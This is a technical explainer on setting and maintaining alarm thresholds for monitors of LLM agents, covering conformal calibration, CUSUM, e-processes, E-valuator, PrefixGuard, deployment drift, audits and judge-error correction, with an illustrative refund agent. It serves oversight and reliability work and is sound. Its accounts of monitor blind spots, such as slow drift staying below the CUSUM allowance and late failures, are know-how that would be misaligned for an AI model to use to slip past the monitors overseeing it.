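The three methods respond differently when the data can't support the limit. Learn-then-Test returns no threshold. Conformal risk control falls back on the most cautious setting, which is to flag everything if the limit is on missed errors, or to flag nothing if it is on false alarms. Flagging nothing leaves every failure in place, so an operator who automates the calculation should make sure that an empty result doesn't turn the monitor off unnoticed.

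If the calibration set is too small, the operator can label more runs, pool similar groups, or accept a looser error limit or lower confidence. If the agent fails too often, more labels won't help. Until the agent improves, the operator can send the withheld requests to clerks, if there are enough clerks to handle at least the share that Kotte's formula gives.

### A limit on false alarms says nothing about misses

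The binomial correction uses only successful runs, so it can't be used to estimate how many failures the threshold will catch. A detector that scored runs at random could meet a 5% false alarm limit and would catch only about 5% of failures. Tong and colleagues note that without assumptions about the data, they can't prove their thresholds come close to the lowest possible miss rate.

In *PrefixGuard*, 25 of 48 trained monitors raised no alarm on any test run when the false alarm limit was 10%. The monitors sorted runs into a limited number of risk states, and successful runs reached the riskiest state so often that only a threshold above that state could keep false alarms within the limit. The 25 included all 12 monitors for WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. On τ²-bench, however, one version caught 84% of failures with a false alarm rate of 8.8%.

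To limit misses as well, the operator can apply the same correction to failing runs. Limiting misses to 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 failures, with the threshold set just below their lowest score. The refund agent would produce that many failures in about 295 runs at a 20% failure rate, or about 2,950 runs at a 2% rate. The two limits may also conflict. Catching 95% of the refund agent's failures requires a threshold of 0.25, which raises alarms on 40% of the successful runs, so no threshold on this score keeps both error rates to 5% or less.

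*Learn then Bet* (2026) bounds both types of error for a monitor that decides when to stop an agent, and uses the same runs to train and calibrate the monitor. On SWE-bench Lite, with an 8-billion-parameter coding agent, the monitor saved 34% of the tokens and raised the precision of the agent's outputs from 18.3% to 21.6%, with a false alarm rate of 13.6%.

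## Raising alarms while a run is still going

False alarms add up over the steps of a run, as they did for the monitors of coding agents. If the refund agent's monitor wrongly flags 2% of the steps in successful runs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33% for a run of 20 steps and 64% for a run of 50. (These and all later figures for the refund agent are illustrative.)

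False alarms within a run are rarely independent. An unusual request may raise the score at every step, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs. With a 2% false-alarm rate per step, the share of 20-step runs with at least one false alarm therefore usually lies between 2% and 33%. An operator can't calculate this share from the per-step rate and has to measure it on whole runs.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measures the effect of repeated testing in a related task, which is monitoring a stream of results for changes in a model judge. A standard statistical test, repeated along each stream without correction for the repetition, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

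### Thresholding the worst score in a run

Dubey uses the simplest remedy, which is to set the threshold using the highest score from each successful calibration run, with the binomial correction if the limit has to hold with high confidence. This works because a run triggers an alarm at some step if and only if its highest score crosses the threshold. The method doesn't assume that steps are independent, and the operator doesn't need to know a run's length in advance.

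The limit then applies to successful runs as a whole, and long runs are more likely to raise a false alarm than short ones. If half of the successful runs have 10 steps, half have 30, and the steps are independent, a 5% limit means false alarms in about 2.6% of the short runs and 7.5% of the long ones.

A single threshold also ignores differences between steps. Suppose the refund agent's payment step normally scores around 0.50 and its identity check around 0.05. The threshold has to be above 0.50, so an identity check that scores 0.40, eight times its usual value, raises no alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* names this as a limitation of the method and suggests a separate threshold for each step.

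### Adding up small excesses

Some failures never produce one very high score. They produce a series of slightly high ones, and a monitor can detect these by adding them up. Dubey's monitor does this with CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method that E. S. Page published in 1954. The running total at step $t$ is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa),$$

where $z_t$ is the step's score in standard deviations above the average for successful runs, and κ is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at every step. The total starts at 0 and can't go below it.

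The examples below use κ = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 2.5. In the first refund run, the agent gradually drifts from the request. In the second, one lookup returns an error and the agent recovers.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting run, $z_t$ | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Drifting run, $S_t$ | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Recovering run, $z_t$ | 0.1 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
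| Recovering run, $S_t$ | 0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

At the second step of the drifting run, for example, the total is 0 + 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. It crosses 2.5 at the sixth step, while the recovering run's total never does. A threshold of 2 on the individual scores would have flagged the recovering run and missed the drifting one.

The reset at zero stops a good start from hiding a later failure. Without it, ten ordinary steps with $z_t = 0$ would bring the total to −5, and the drifting run would have to make up that deficit before triggering an alarm. Excesses that average less than the allowance κ don't build up, so a slow enough drift can go undetected.

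Dubey keeps separate totals for the step's text, its token uncertainty and its actions, and raises an alarm when the largest crosses the threshold. A change that affects only the four token-uncertainty features would be diluted in an average over all 43 or more. In simulated data, keeping separate totals mattered more than the choice of prediction network.

### Likelihood ratios and e-processes

A second way to accumulate evidence asks how much more typical the scores so far are of failing runs than of successful ones:

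$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_1, \ldots, s_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(s_1, \ldots, s_t)}.$$

Suppose that 40% of the steps in failing refund runs have a high score, compared with 10% in successful runs, and that steps are independent. Each high score multiplies the ratio by 0.40/0.10 = 4, and each low score multiplies it by 0.60/0.90, or two thirds. The ratio starts at 1:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
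|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Low | High | High | Low | High |
| Ratio | 0.67 | 2.7 | 10.7 | 7.1 | 28.4 |

For a false alarm limit α of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α, or 20, which happens here at the fifth step.

This works because the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. In a successful run, the next step multiplies it by 4 with probability 0.1 and by ⅔ with probability 0.9. Since 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × ⅔ = 1, the ratio stays the same on average. Suppose the gambler starts with one dollar and stops on reaching 20. If the probability of reaching 20 is $q$, the average final amount is at least $20q$ dollars. The average in a fair game stays at one dollar, so $q$ can't exceed 1/20.

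This result, Ville's inequality, holds however long the run lasts and however often the monitor checks it. A non-negative sequence that starts at 1 and is fair in this sense is called a test martingale, and an e-process is any non-negative sequence that never exceeds a test martingale. In the *Who Drifted* tests, an e-process raised false alarms on only 3% of unchanged streams. A calibrated relative of CUSUM also stayed within its false-alarm limit, but missed a subtle change that the e-process detected.

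In failing runs, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows faster on average than that of any other e-process, but it may still take many steps to raise an alarm. In the refund example, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln ⅔ ≈ 0.31 per step in a failing run and has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so an alarm takes around ten steps. Loosening the limit from 5% to 20% cuts this to around five.

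The ratio also reacts slowly to failures that begin late, because it has no reset. After ten low scores it is down to 0.017, and it needs six high scores in a row to reach 20, compared with three at the start of a run. A reset would fix this but make the game unfair, because the gambler would get new money after every loss. The threshold of 1/α would then be invalid, and the operator would have to set one from successful runs.

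### E-valuator

The catch with the likelihood ratio is that nobody knows the two distributions. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, estimate the ratio from labelled runs that a verifier (any model that scores each step) has already scored. They use half of the runs to train a separate logistic regression for each step number. It takes all the scores up to that step and estimates the chance of success, $\hat g_t$. With $\hat\pi$ for the overall share of runs that succeed, the estimated ratio is

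$$\hat M_t = \frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t} \times \frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}.$$

If 80% of refund runs succeed and the scores so far suggest a 50% chance of success, the ratio is 1 × 4 = 4.

An estimated ratio needs its own threshold because small errors can make the ratio grow on average even in successful runs. Suppose the true share of high scores in successful refund runs is 15%, but the operator has estimated 10%. Each step then multiplies the ratio by 0.15 × 4 + 0.85 × ⅔ ≈ 1.17 on average. After 20 steps the average ratio in successful runs is about 22, so the argument behind the 1/α threshold no longer holds.

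Sadhuka and colleagues therefore use the other half of the runs to set the threshold, applying the binomial correction to the highest ratio that each successful run reaches. They assign 90% of the overall limit to the false alarm rate and 10% to the chance of a bad threshold. For an overall limit of 5%, this takes at least 116 successful runs in the threshold half, or about 290 labelled refund runs in total at a 20% failure rate. At a 2% failure rate, about 237 labelled runs would meet the same minimum, but only about five of them would be failures. That is far too few to estimate the ratio, whereas a threshold on the worst score can be set without any failures.

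They tested the method on six datasets, with verifiers that were mostly weak:

| Dataset | Agent | Verifier | Verifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical exam questions | OctoTools | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.70 |
| MATH, competition problems | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process-reward model | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.65 |
| AIME, harder competition problems | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process-reward model | 0.62 |
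| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.60 |
| MMLU-Pro, questions in many subjects | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process-reward model | 0.59 |

OctoTools and Aviary are tool-using agents, while Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned step by step without tools. A process-reward model is a trained verifier that rates each reasoning step.

The first of four baselines, the raw verifier, raises an alarm when the stated chance of success drops below α. The second, the calibrated verifier, does the same after isotonic regression. The third applies the binomial correction to the worst raw score in each run. The fourth, randomized Ville, uses the estimated ratio with a threshold of 1/α, which it multiplies by a random number between 0 and 1 at the last step to catch more failures.

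E-valuator stayed within the false alarm limit on all six datasets, and no other method that did so detected more failures. On HotpotQA with a 40% limit, the results were:

| Method | Failures detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Worst raw score, corrected threshold | 36% | 12% |
| Raw verifier | 84% | 60% |
| Randomized Ville | 84% | 41% |

The gap between 78% and 36% exaggerates the benefit, because the corrected threshold raised less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed. Claude Haiku writes its probability as text, so there are probably few distinct values to choose a threshold from. A fairer comparison also includes the raw verifier. It and the corrected threshold both use the lowest chance of success stated in a run, so their results are two points on the same ROC curve. At a false alarm rate of 31%, a straight line between those points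 gives 55% detection, which is still well below 78%.

A 40% limit is far looser than most operators would accept. At E-valuator's measured rates, the refund agent's monitor would catch 156 of 200 failures and raise 248 false alarms, so only 39% of its alarms would be correct.

Early alarms can also save computation by stopping runs that are going to fail. On MATH, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's accuracy (49% of problems solved instead of 57%) while using 84% of the tokens. This is only slightly better than skipping 16% of the problems at random, which would keep about 84% of the accuracy for about 84% of the tokens. The best result Sadhuka and colleagues report is 90% of the accuracy for 80% of the tokens. On MATH, the raw, calibrated and worst-score methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy, because their alarms came after the agent had done most of the work.

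Some of the improvement may have little to do with accumulation. Many of the alarms on MATH came right after the first step, when only one score was available. The ratio's advantage there is that it compares each score with what is normal at that step.

### Why calibrated step probabilities don't limit false alarms

The verifier exceeded its false alarm limits even though it was calibrated. One reason is that calibration concerns how often runs with a given score succeed, while the false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that get flagged.

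Sadhuka and colleagues give an example with a very unreliable agent. Out of 100,000 runs, 99,000 have an estimated 0.5% chance of success and 1,000 have an estimated 50% chance. Both estimates are exactly right, so 495 runs in the first group succeed and 500 in the second. An operator who wants a 1% false alarm rate might flag every run whose estimated chance of success is at most 1%. That flags the whole first group, including 495 of the 995 successful runs, so the false alarm rate is about 50%.

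A second problem is that false alarms can accumulate over repeated checks. Suppose that at every step, the refund monitor gives 100 of 1,000 runs a 90% chance of failure, and 90 of those 100 do fail, so the score is calibrated at each step. If the 90 failing runs are the same every time but the 10 successful ones are different, then after 20 steps the monitor has flagged 90 failing runs and 200 successful ones. The false alarm rate has risen from 1.25% at a single step to 25% over the run, and fewer than a third of the flagged runs fail.

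### How late the alarms arrive

An alarm is much less useful after the refund agent has paid than before. Papers measure how early alarms come in different ways, and the choice of measure can change which monitor ranks higher. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* defines detection delay as the share of a run's steps that have passed when a correct alarm is raised, averaged over the failures the monitor catches. *PrefixGuard* reports lead, the share of the run that remains after the alarm, averaged over all failures, with a missed failure counting as 0.

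Suppose monitor A catches 100 of 200 failing refund runs, each 40% of the way through. Monitor B catches the same 100 at the same point, and another 60 when the run is 90% complete. B is better, but its average delay over the failures it catches is longer, at 59% of the run compared with A's 40%. Lead is the share of the run remaining at the alarm, averaged over all 200 failures with misses counted as zero. It is 33% for B and 30% for A, so it ranks them correctly. For the refund agent, a more direct measure is the share of failures flagged before the payment.

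*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compared E-valuator with a single threshold on the worst score. On MATH problems, the single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than E-valuator did. Part of this gap may come from extra detections that E-valuator made late. When the thresholds gave equally strong guarantees, the two methods detected about the same share of wrong solutions, so accumulating evidence across steps had no clear advantage. When E-valuator used the 1/α threshold instead of its own, it exceeded the 5% and 10% limits for one of the two models, Mistral-7B.

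These results look less favourable to E-valuator than those in its own paper, probably because the verifier was better. At a 30% limit, monitors using this verifier caught more than 90% of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions. If one bad step is enough to identify a failure, adding up evidence across steps helps little. Replacing the verifier with the model's own token probabilities cut detection to about 50%, a much larger effect than changing the alarm rule.

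Accumulation also needs time to work. On Dubey's 1,002 planted failures, the CUSUM monitor's advantage over the simpler one, which measures only each step's distance from the average, depended on how many steps were left after the failure began:

| Steps left | Advantage in detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 points |
| 9 or more | 40 points |

The two monitors also score steps differently, so accumulation may not explain the whole gap, but another of Dubey's comparisons supports the explanation. On the same task, the CUSUM monitor caught 38% of failures by a Gemini agent and 57% of failures by a Qwen agent. The Gemini failures had a median of 4 steps left, compared with 8 for the Qwen failures. Among failures with similar numbers of steps left, the monitor caught 53% of Gemini's and 56% of Qwen's.

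With many agents, there isn't that much time. In AFTraj-2K, the outside collection, 61% of failures end within three steps of onset, and neither monitor caught any of these. The CUSUM monitor caught 51% of the failures with at least nine steps remaining, and the simpler one caught 17%, but only 53 of the 771 failures lasted that long. This small group therefore accounts for about 27 of the roughly 37 failures that the CUSUM monitor caught.

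The evidence may also appear late in the run. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how relevant each turn of a failed run was to the failure. Across five collections of dialogues and agent runs, the models rated only 5% to 11% of turns as highly relevant, and the first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run. This fits the weak results for stated confidence halfway through a run. But the models rated completed runs, and may have marked the visible symptom instead of an earlier cause.

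### Monitors trained to warn early

Monitors trained on labelled runs can learn which early signs predict failure. *PrefixGuard* trains its monitor using only the final result of each run. The monitor converts each step into a record of the action, tool, result and status, then assigns the record to one of 16 or 32 learned event types. These event types are fed into a small recurrent network, which updates its risk estimate after each step.

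The operator chooses a warning horizon $H$ before training. With $H = 3$, the network learns to predict whether the run will end in failure within three more steps. With an unlimited horizon, it learns to predict failure at any later point. The threshold comes from the highest risk in each successful calibration run, with a 10% false alarm limit. The results, averaged over three training runs, were:

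| Benchmark | Horizon | Failures caught | False alarm rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| WebArena | Unlimited | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-bench | 3 steps | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| τ²-bench | Unlimited | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| SkillsBench | Unlimited | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 96% | 10% | 22% |
| TerminalBench | Unlimited | 88% | 11% | 62% |

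(SkillsBench tests how well agents use packaged instructions for a task.) Longer horizons always gave earlier warnings, but on three of the four benchmarks the unlimited horizon caught fewer failures than the three-step one. On τ²-bench, the false alarm rate was above the 10% target at every horizon and reached 13% at one. With 718 successful runs for calibration and 718 for testing, 13% is about two standard deviations above the target, and all the horizons used the same runs, so chance could explain much of the excess.

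A much simpler monitor, which measured unusual counts of tool calls, caught every failure on τ²-bench, SkillsBench and TerminalBench. Its lead time was only 4% to 8% of the run, which leaves about one step to act in a 15-step run. Comparing detection rates alone would have made it look like the better monitor.

The long lead times should be treated with caution, because every task in the test data also appears in the training data. A network with an unlimited horizon could do well by recognising a task that agents usually fail, or an agent that is usually weak, before anything has gone wrong. Such a warning might justify sending the request to a person, but rolling back a few steps would be pointless. The paper states that performance on unseen tasks and agents has not been measured. A simpler network without the recurrent memory ranked steps better on two of the benchmarks and worse on the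 other two, so the memory doesn't explain the results.

Baidya and colleagues try to learn which turns matter most. Their monitor gives every turn a risk and a weight, and training adjusts both so that the weighted average of the risks predicts the run's final result. This lets a few turns account for a failure, without anyone labelling the turns. The full set of weights is available only at the end of the run, so a second network learns to estimate them from the run so far. Compared with a network trained to predict the final result from every turn equally, the method raised the best accuracy from 70% to 81% on customer-support dialogues, but only from 75% to 77% on AppWorld, where agents call software tools.

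They also train a policy that decides when to raise the alarm, with a setting for how much accuracy matters compared with speed. An operator can change this setting after deployment without retraining, for example to wait for stronger evidence when false alarms are causing problems.

When a failure ends within three steps, the detector has to recognise the error from the step itself. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who built AFTraj-2K, trained their 7-billion-parameter auditor to do this. At each step, it either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names the faulty step and the agent responsible. The auditor is meant to catch the decisive error, which is the earliest step where a correction could have turned the failure into a success.

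Training starts with pairs of records that differ by one step. The model learns to output "continue" for the record that ends just before the decisive error and to raise an alarm for the one that includes it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for predicting a step close to the one where the error occurred.

On held-out runs from AFTraj-2K, the trained model identified the exact step in 59.5% of failing runs and raised false alarms on 2.4% of successful ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model used as a judge at every step, identified the exact step in 54.0% of failing runs but raised false alarms on 43.2% of successful ones. Repeated checking could explain this high rate even if the judge rarely erred on any single step. If errors were independent, a 5.5% false alarm rate per step would produce a false alarm in about 43% of ten-step runs.

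The 2.4% false alarm rate is probably an underestimate for live use. Zhang and colleagues kept only successful runs with no invalid tool calls and no turns that strayed from the task, so their data largely lacks runs in which an agent made a mistake and recovered, which are likely to cause false alarms. Their external test, Who&When, contains only failed runs, so it can't measure how often the model would interrupt good ones. The model also returns a verdict without a score, so an operator who finds the false alarm rate too high has no threshold to raise.

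## Keeping a threshold valid after deployment

A threshold keeps its error rates only while new runs resemble the ones used to set it. A new model version, prompt, tool, sampling temperature or mix of requests can change an agent's scores.

Suppose that 90% of successful refund runs involve one item and have a false alarm rate of 5%, while the other 10% involve several items and have a rate of 55%. The overall rate is 10%. If a holiday sale raises the share of multi-item runs to 30%, the overall rate doubles to 20%, although neither the agent nor the monitor has changed. (These figures and all later ones for the refund agent are illustrative.)

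Measured shifts can be larger. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that compares texts for similarity. Its threshold raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, which would normally put the false alarm rate below 1.6% with 95% confidence. On 192 new legitimate replies, with different request templates and source formats, it flagged 8% for one model and 36% for the other. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a similar failure for a monitor that reads an agent's internal activations. Calibration data put the false alarm rate at no more than 8.9%, but in testing it was 18.7%. A result that bad would have had less than a 0.2% chance of occurring if both datasets had come from the same distribution.

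The model can also change without the operator's knowledge. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update the weights, safety policies and serving software of hosted models while the API address stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 such addresses every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, on 29 of them. Their test sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and compares the average log probabilities with earlier ones. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks of one address cost \$0.14 a year. The test needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the addresses they could reach through the OpenRouter gateway returned them. It also can't show whether a change affects the agent's work, so a positive result is a reason to test the threshold again.

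Models that do a task about equally well can need very different thresholds. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, trained five small language models to decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The thresholds chosen for the models ranged from 0.13 to 0.62, though each produced a false alarm rate between 3.5% and 4.2%.

### Losing the threshold or the ranking

Some changes move the scores without changing their order. Suppose a new model writes longer replies and every refund score rises by 0.10. The AUROC stays at 0.91, but a threshold of 0.60 now flags every run that used to score above 0.50. Raising the threshold to 0.70 restores the old error rates. In practice, the operator doesn't know the size of the shift and has to reset the threshold using new successful runs. For a 5% limit on false alarms, 59 successful runs are enough.

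After other changes, failing runs no longer tend to score higher than successful ones. No threshold can then separate them, so the operator has to refit or replace the score.

Dubey tested whether a monitor fitted to one model's successful runs works on another model:

| Monitor fitted to | Used on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.527 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.885 |
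| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | About 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.556 |

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama had the same tasks, tools and planted faults. The transferred monitor raised false alarms on 75% of Llama's successful runs. A higher threshold would have reduced them, but with an AUROC of 0.527, the monitor would still have done little better than random alarms. Refitting it to Llama's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so those runs were not especially hard to rank. The result for the smaller Qwen model is less clear, because even a monitor fitted to its own runs barely beat chance.

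Refitting takes 1.7 seconds, so most of the effort goes into collecting and labelling runs. Refitting doesn't always work. In a set of 55 runs at a temperature of 0.9, a monitor that Dubey had fitted to successful runs at the same temperature still raised false alarms on 36% of them. This may be partly because the sample was small, since the same 55 runs had to provide the data for both fitting and testing.

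The monitor's result on AFTraj-2K is harder to interpret. Its AUROC was 0.745, but it caught only 4.8% of failures with a 5% false alarm budget. Dubey concludes that the ranking transferred but the threshold did not. Whether a new threshold would help depends on the monitor's actual false alarm rate on AFTraj-2K. If that rate was far below 5%, a lower threshold would catch more failures within the budget. If it was close to 5%, the threshold was already about right, and the operator would need a larger budget or a better score. Most failures in that collection end soon after they begin, which suggests that the score is at least part of the problem.

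Operators need new labelled runs that include failures to tell which problem they have. With 20 failures among 100 refund runs, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06 or 0.07, which is small enough to detect a drop from 0.91 to 0.53 but not a drop from 0.91 to 0.85.

Model judges can also become worse at ranking outputs. *MOSS* (2026) describes a system that uses judges to monitor search and recommendation results. When its developers gave GPT-5 scoring instructions tuned for OpenAI's o3, the AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.528. For Gemini, it fell from 0.856 to 0.668.

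Exact checks seem to transfer better. Dubey applied the checks written for Qwen's runs to Llama 3.1 8B without changing them, and they caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms on 10 successful runs. With so few successful runs, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

### Auditing runs without an alarm

If clerks check only the flagged refunds, the operator never learns about the failures that the detector missed. The operator can estimate how many there are by auditing a random sample of the unflagged runs. In the refund example, 40 of the 760 unflagged runs fail, so an audit of 100 finds about 5, which suggests 38 misses in total. Since the detector caught 160 failures, its estimated detection rate is 81%. But 5 failures in 100 are compatible with a true failure rate from 1.6% to 11.3% among unflagged runs, so the detection rate could be between 65% and 93%.

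If an audit of 100 unflagged runs finds no failures, the failure rate among all unflagged runs could still be about 3%. If the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day, that rate among its unflagged runs would mean 23 missed failures a day.

Audits are much less informative when the agent is reliable. At a base failure rate of 2%, 886 runs raise no alarm and 4 of them fail. An audit of 100 of these runs would find no failures about 64% of the time, and the 3% upper bound would then be consistent with 26 misses, more than the 20 failures that occur in total. To find five misses on average, the operator would have to audit about 1,100 unflagged runs, collected over days or weeks.

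The operator could audit more of the runs that score just below the threshold. Suppose 60 of the 100 audits go to the 270 runs scoring between 0.25 and 0.60, and 40 go to the 490 runs below 0.25. Each failure found in the upper group then counts as 4.5 failures, and each one in the lower group as about 12. This reduces the standard error of the estimated number of misses only slightly, from 17 to about 15. Leaving out the lowest-scoring runs would be a mistake, because they may include failures that the score can't detect.

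Human auditors also miss failures. In Zhang and colleagues' study of the coffee brand's ordering agent, two people independently labeled 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They disagreed on 8 conversations, and 7 of those contained a real defect that one of them had missed. An audit by one person is therefore likely to underestimate the number of failures the detector missed.

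### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A model judge can check far more runs than people can, but its errors distort the failure rate. If it detects a share $D$ of failures and has a false alarm rate of $F$, the share of runs it flags is $pD + (1-p)F$, where $p$ is the true failure rate. Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes in terms of failure rates:

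$$\hat p = \frac{\text{share flagged} - F}{D - F}.$$

Suppose a judge flags 55% of failed runs and 5% of successful ones, about the rates Dubey measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If it flags 15% of refund runs, the estimated failure rate is (0.15 − 0.05)/(0.55 − 0.05), or 20%.

The accuracy of the estimated failure rate depends on how accurately the judge's two error rates are measured. Dubey's 95% interval for the judge's false alarm rate runs from 2% to 13%. With detection fixed at 55%, the estimated failure rate is 25% at the low end of that interval and 5% at the high end. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate, and operators should report both together.

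False alarms matter most when failures are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation. At a 2% failure rate, the refund judge flags 6% of runs, and most of those flags are false alarms. If the correction assumed a false alarm rate of 5% but the actual rate were 6%, the corrected estimate would be 4%, twice the true failure rate.

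With too few labels, the corrected rate can be negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for a film catalogue fell below zero because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels. The formula also fails for a detector that never flags anything, such as the ordering agent's quality gate, because the corrected rate is zero or less whatever the true rate is.

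Reusing a judge's error rates after a model update is risky, because one model's mistakes may be harder to recognise than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. The judge's $D - F$ was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 13 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. To tell whether an update helped, an operator therefore needs human-labelled outputs from both versions.

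A method called PPI++ did better in Fiedler's tests. It starts from the failure rate in a sample labelled by people, then adjusts for how typical that sample is:

$$\hat p = \text{failure rate in the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{share flagged overall} - \text{share flagged in the sample}).$$

Suppose people find 22 failures in a random sample of 100 refund runs. The judge flags 17% of the sample but only 15% of all runs, so failures are probably slightly overrepresented in the sample. PPI++ multiplies this 2-point difference by a factor λ, which depends on the quality of the judge. Here λ is about 0.63, which lowers the estimate from 22% to 20.7%. If the judge is useless, λ approaches 0 and the estimate depends only on the human labels. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

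### Routine upkeep

Keeping a threshold valid starts with logging every run's scores, alarms and repairs, along with the versions of the model, prompt and tools. Without the versions, an operator who notices a shift can't trace it to a particular change.

The alarm rate is the easiest number to watch, but it doesn't show why alarms have increased. The refund monitor raises 240 alarms per 1,000 requests on average, and random variation alone would keep the daily count between about 213 and 267 on 95% of days. If the count jumps to 350, the base failure rate could have risen from 20% to 36%, which would mean the monitor is working and the agent needs attention. The false alarm rate could instead have risen from 10% to 24%, which would point to a problem with the threshold or the score. Labelling a few dozen of the alarms would show which is more likely, because about 80% would be correct in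 the first case and 46% in the second.

Comparing whole score distributions can reveal changes below the threshold. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) names the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the Population Stability Index as standard tools. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap, at any score, between the shares of runs below that score in two periods. If 49% of refund runs used to score below 0.25 and now only 35% do, this largest gap is at least 14 points. With 1,000 runs in each period, chance alone would produce a gap above 6 points less than 5% of the time. The test doesn't show whether the agent or the monitor caused the change.

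Operators should test the changes they can control before deploying them. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends treating a model update like a new version of a software library, with automatic checks that block it until it meets set standards. For the refund agent, these checks could include the AUROC and the false alarm rate, measured again with the new model on a fixed set of test requests.

An operator can run a new threshold alongside the old one for a while without letting the new one trigger repairs. Only the runs that the two thresholds treat differently need labels. For a move from 0.60 to 0.85, these are the 124 runs with scores between the two, and the labels show whether enough of them fail to make repair worthwhile.

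Repair makes false alarms hard to count, because nobody sees how a repaired run would otherwise have ended. Where a failure does little harm, the operator can leave a random tenth of the flagged runs unrepaired. For the refund agent that is 24 runs a day, of which about 16 fail and 8 succeed. If repair rescues a failing run with probability 0.4 and breaks a successful one with probability 0.1, leaving these runs unrepaired loses a net five to six successes a day. Comparing them with the repaired runs also shows whether repair still helps. For large refunds, the operator can have a clerk check the flagged runs, or let them finish unrepaired in a copy of the system.

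Recalibrating only on successful runs that raised no alarm would set the threshold too low. In the refund example, this leaves out the 80 successful runs with the highest scores. A threshold set to flag 5% of the remaining 720 would flag 36 of them plus all 80 that were left out, so the actual false alarm rate would be 14.5%. Leaving a random share of all runs unrepaired and calibrating only on those avoids this bias.

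A threshold needs to be recalibrated after any change to the model, prompt, tools or temperature, and whenever audits show that error rates have changed. However, recalibrating very often raises the chance of setting a bad threshold at some point. If each new threshold has a 5% chance of exceeding the false alarm limit, and the calibration sets are independent, monthly recalibration has a 46% chance of producing at least one bad threshold in a year.

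### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the threshold after every result. Kotte applies a version of it to language-model outputs. For a score that rises with the chance of failure, the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the threshold, α is the acceptable share of requests that end in an undetected failure, and γ is the step size. The error $e_t$ is 1 if request $t$ ended in such a failure and 0 otherwise. (Kotte prints the same update for a score that rises with reliability, where the sign should be reversed.)

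With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each undetected wrong refund lowers the threshold by 0.0095 and every other request raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when 5% of requests end in an undetected wrong refund. If that share rises to 10%, the threshold falls by about 0.05 over the next 100 requests.

Summing the updates over $T$ requests gives an average error of $\alpha - (\theta_{T+1} - \theta_1)/(\gamma T)$, as long as the threshold never reaches the end of its range. Since refund scores run from 0 to 1, the average is within $1/(\gamma T)$ of the target $\alpha$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, this margin is 10 percentage points after 1,000 requests and 1 point after 10,000, so the guarantee is weak in the short run.

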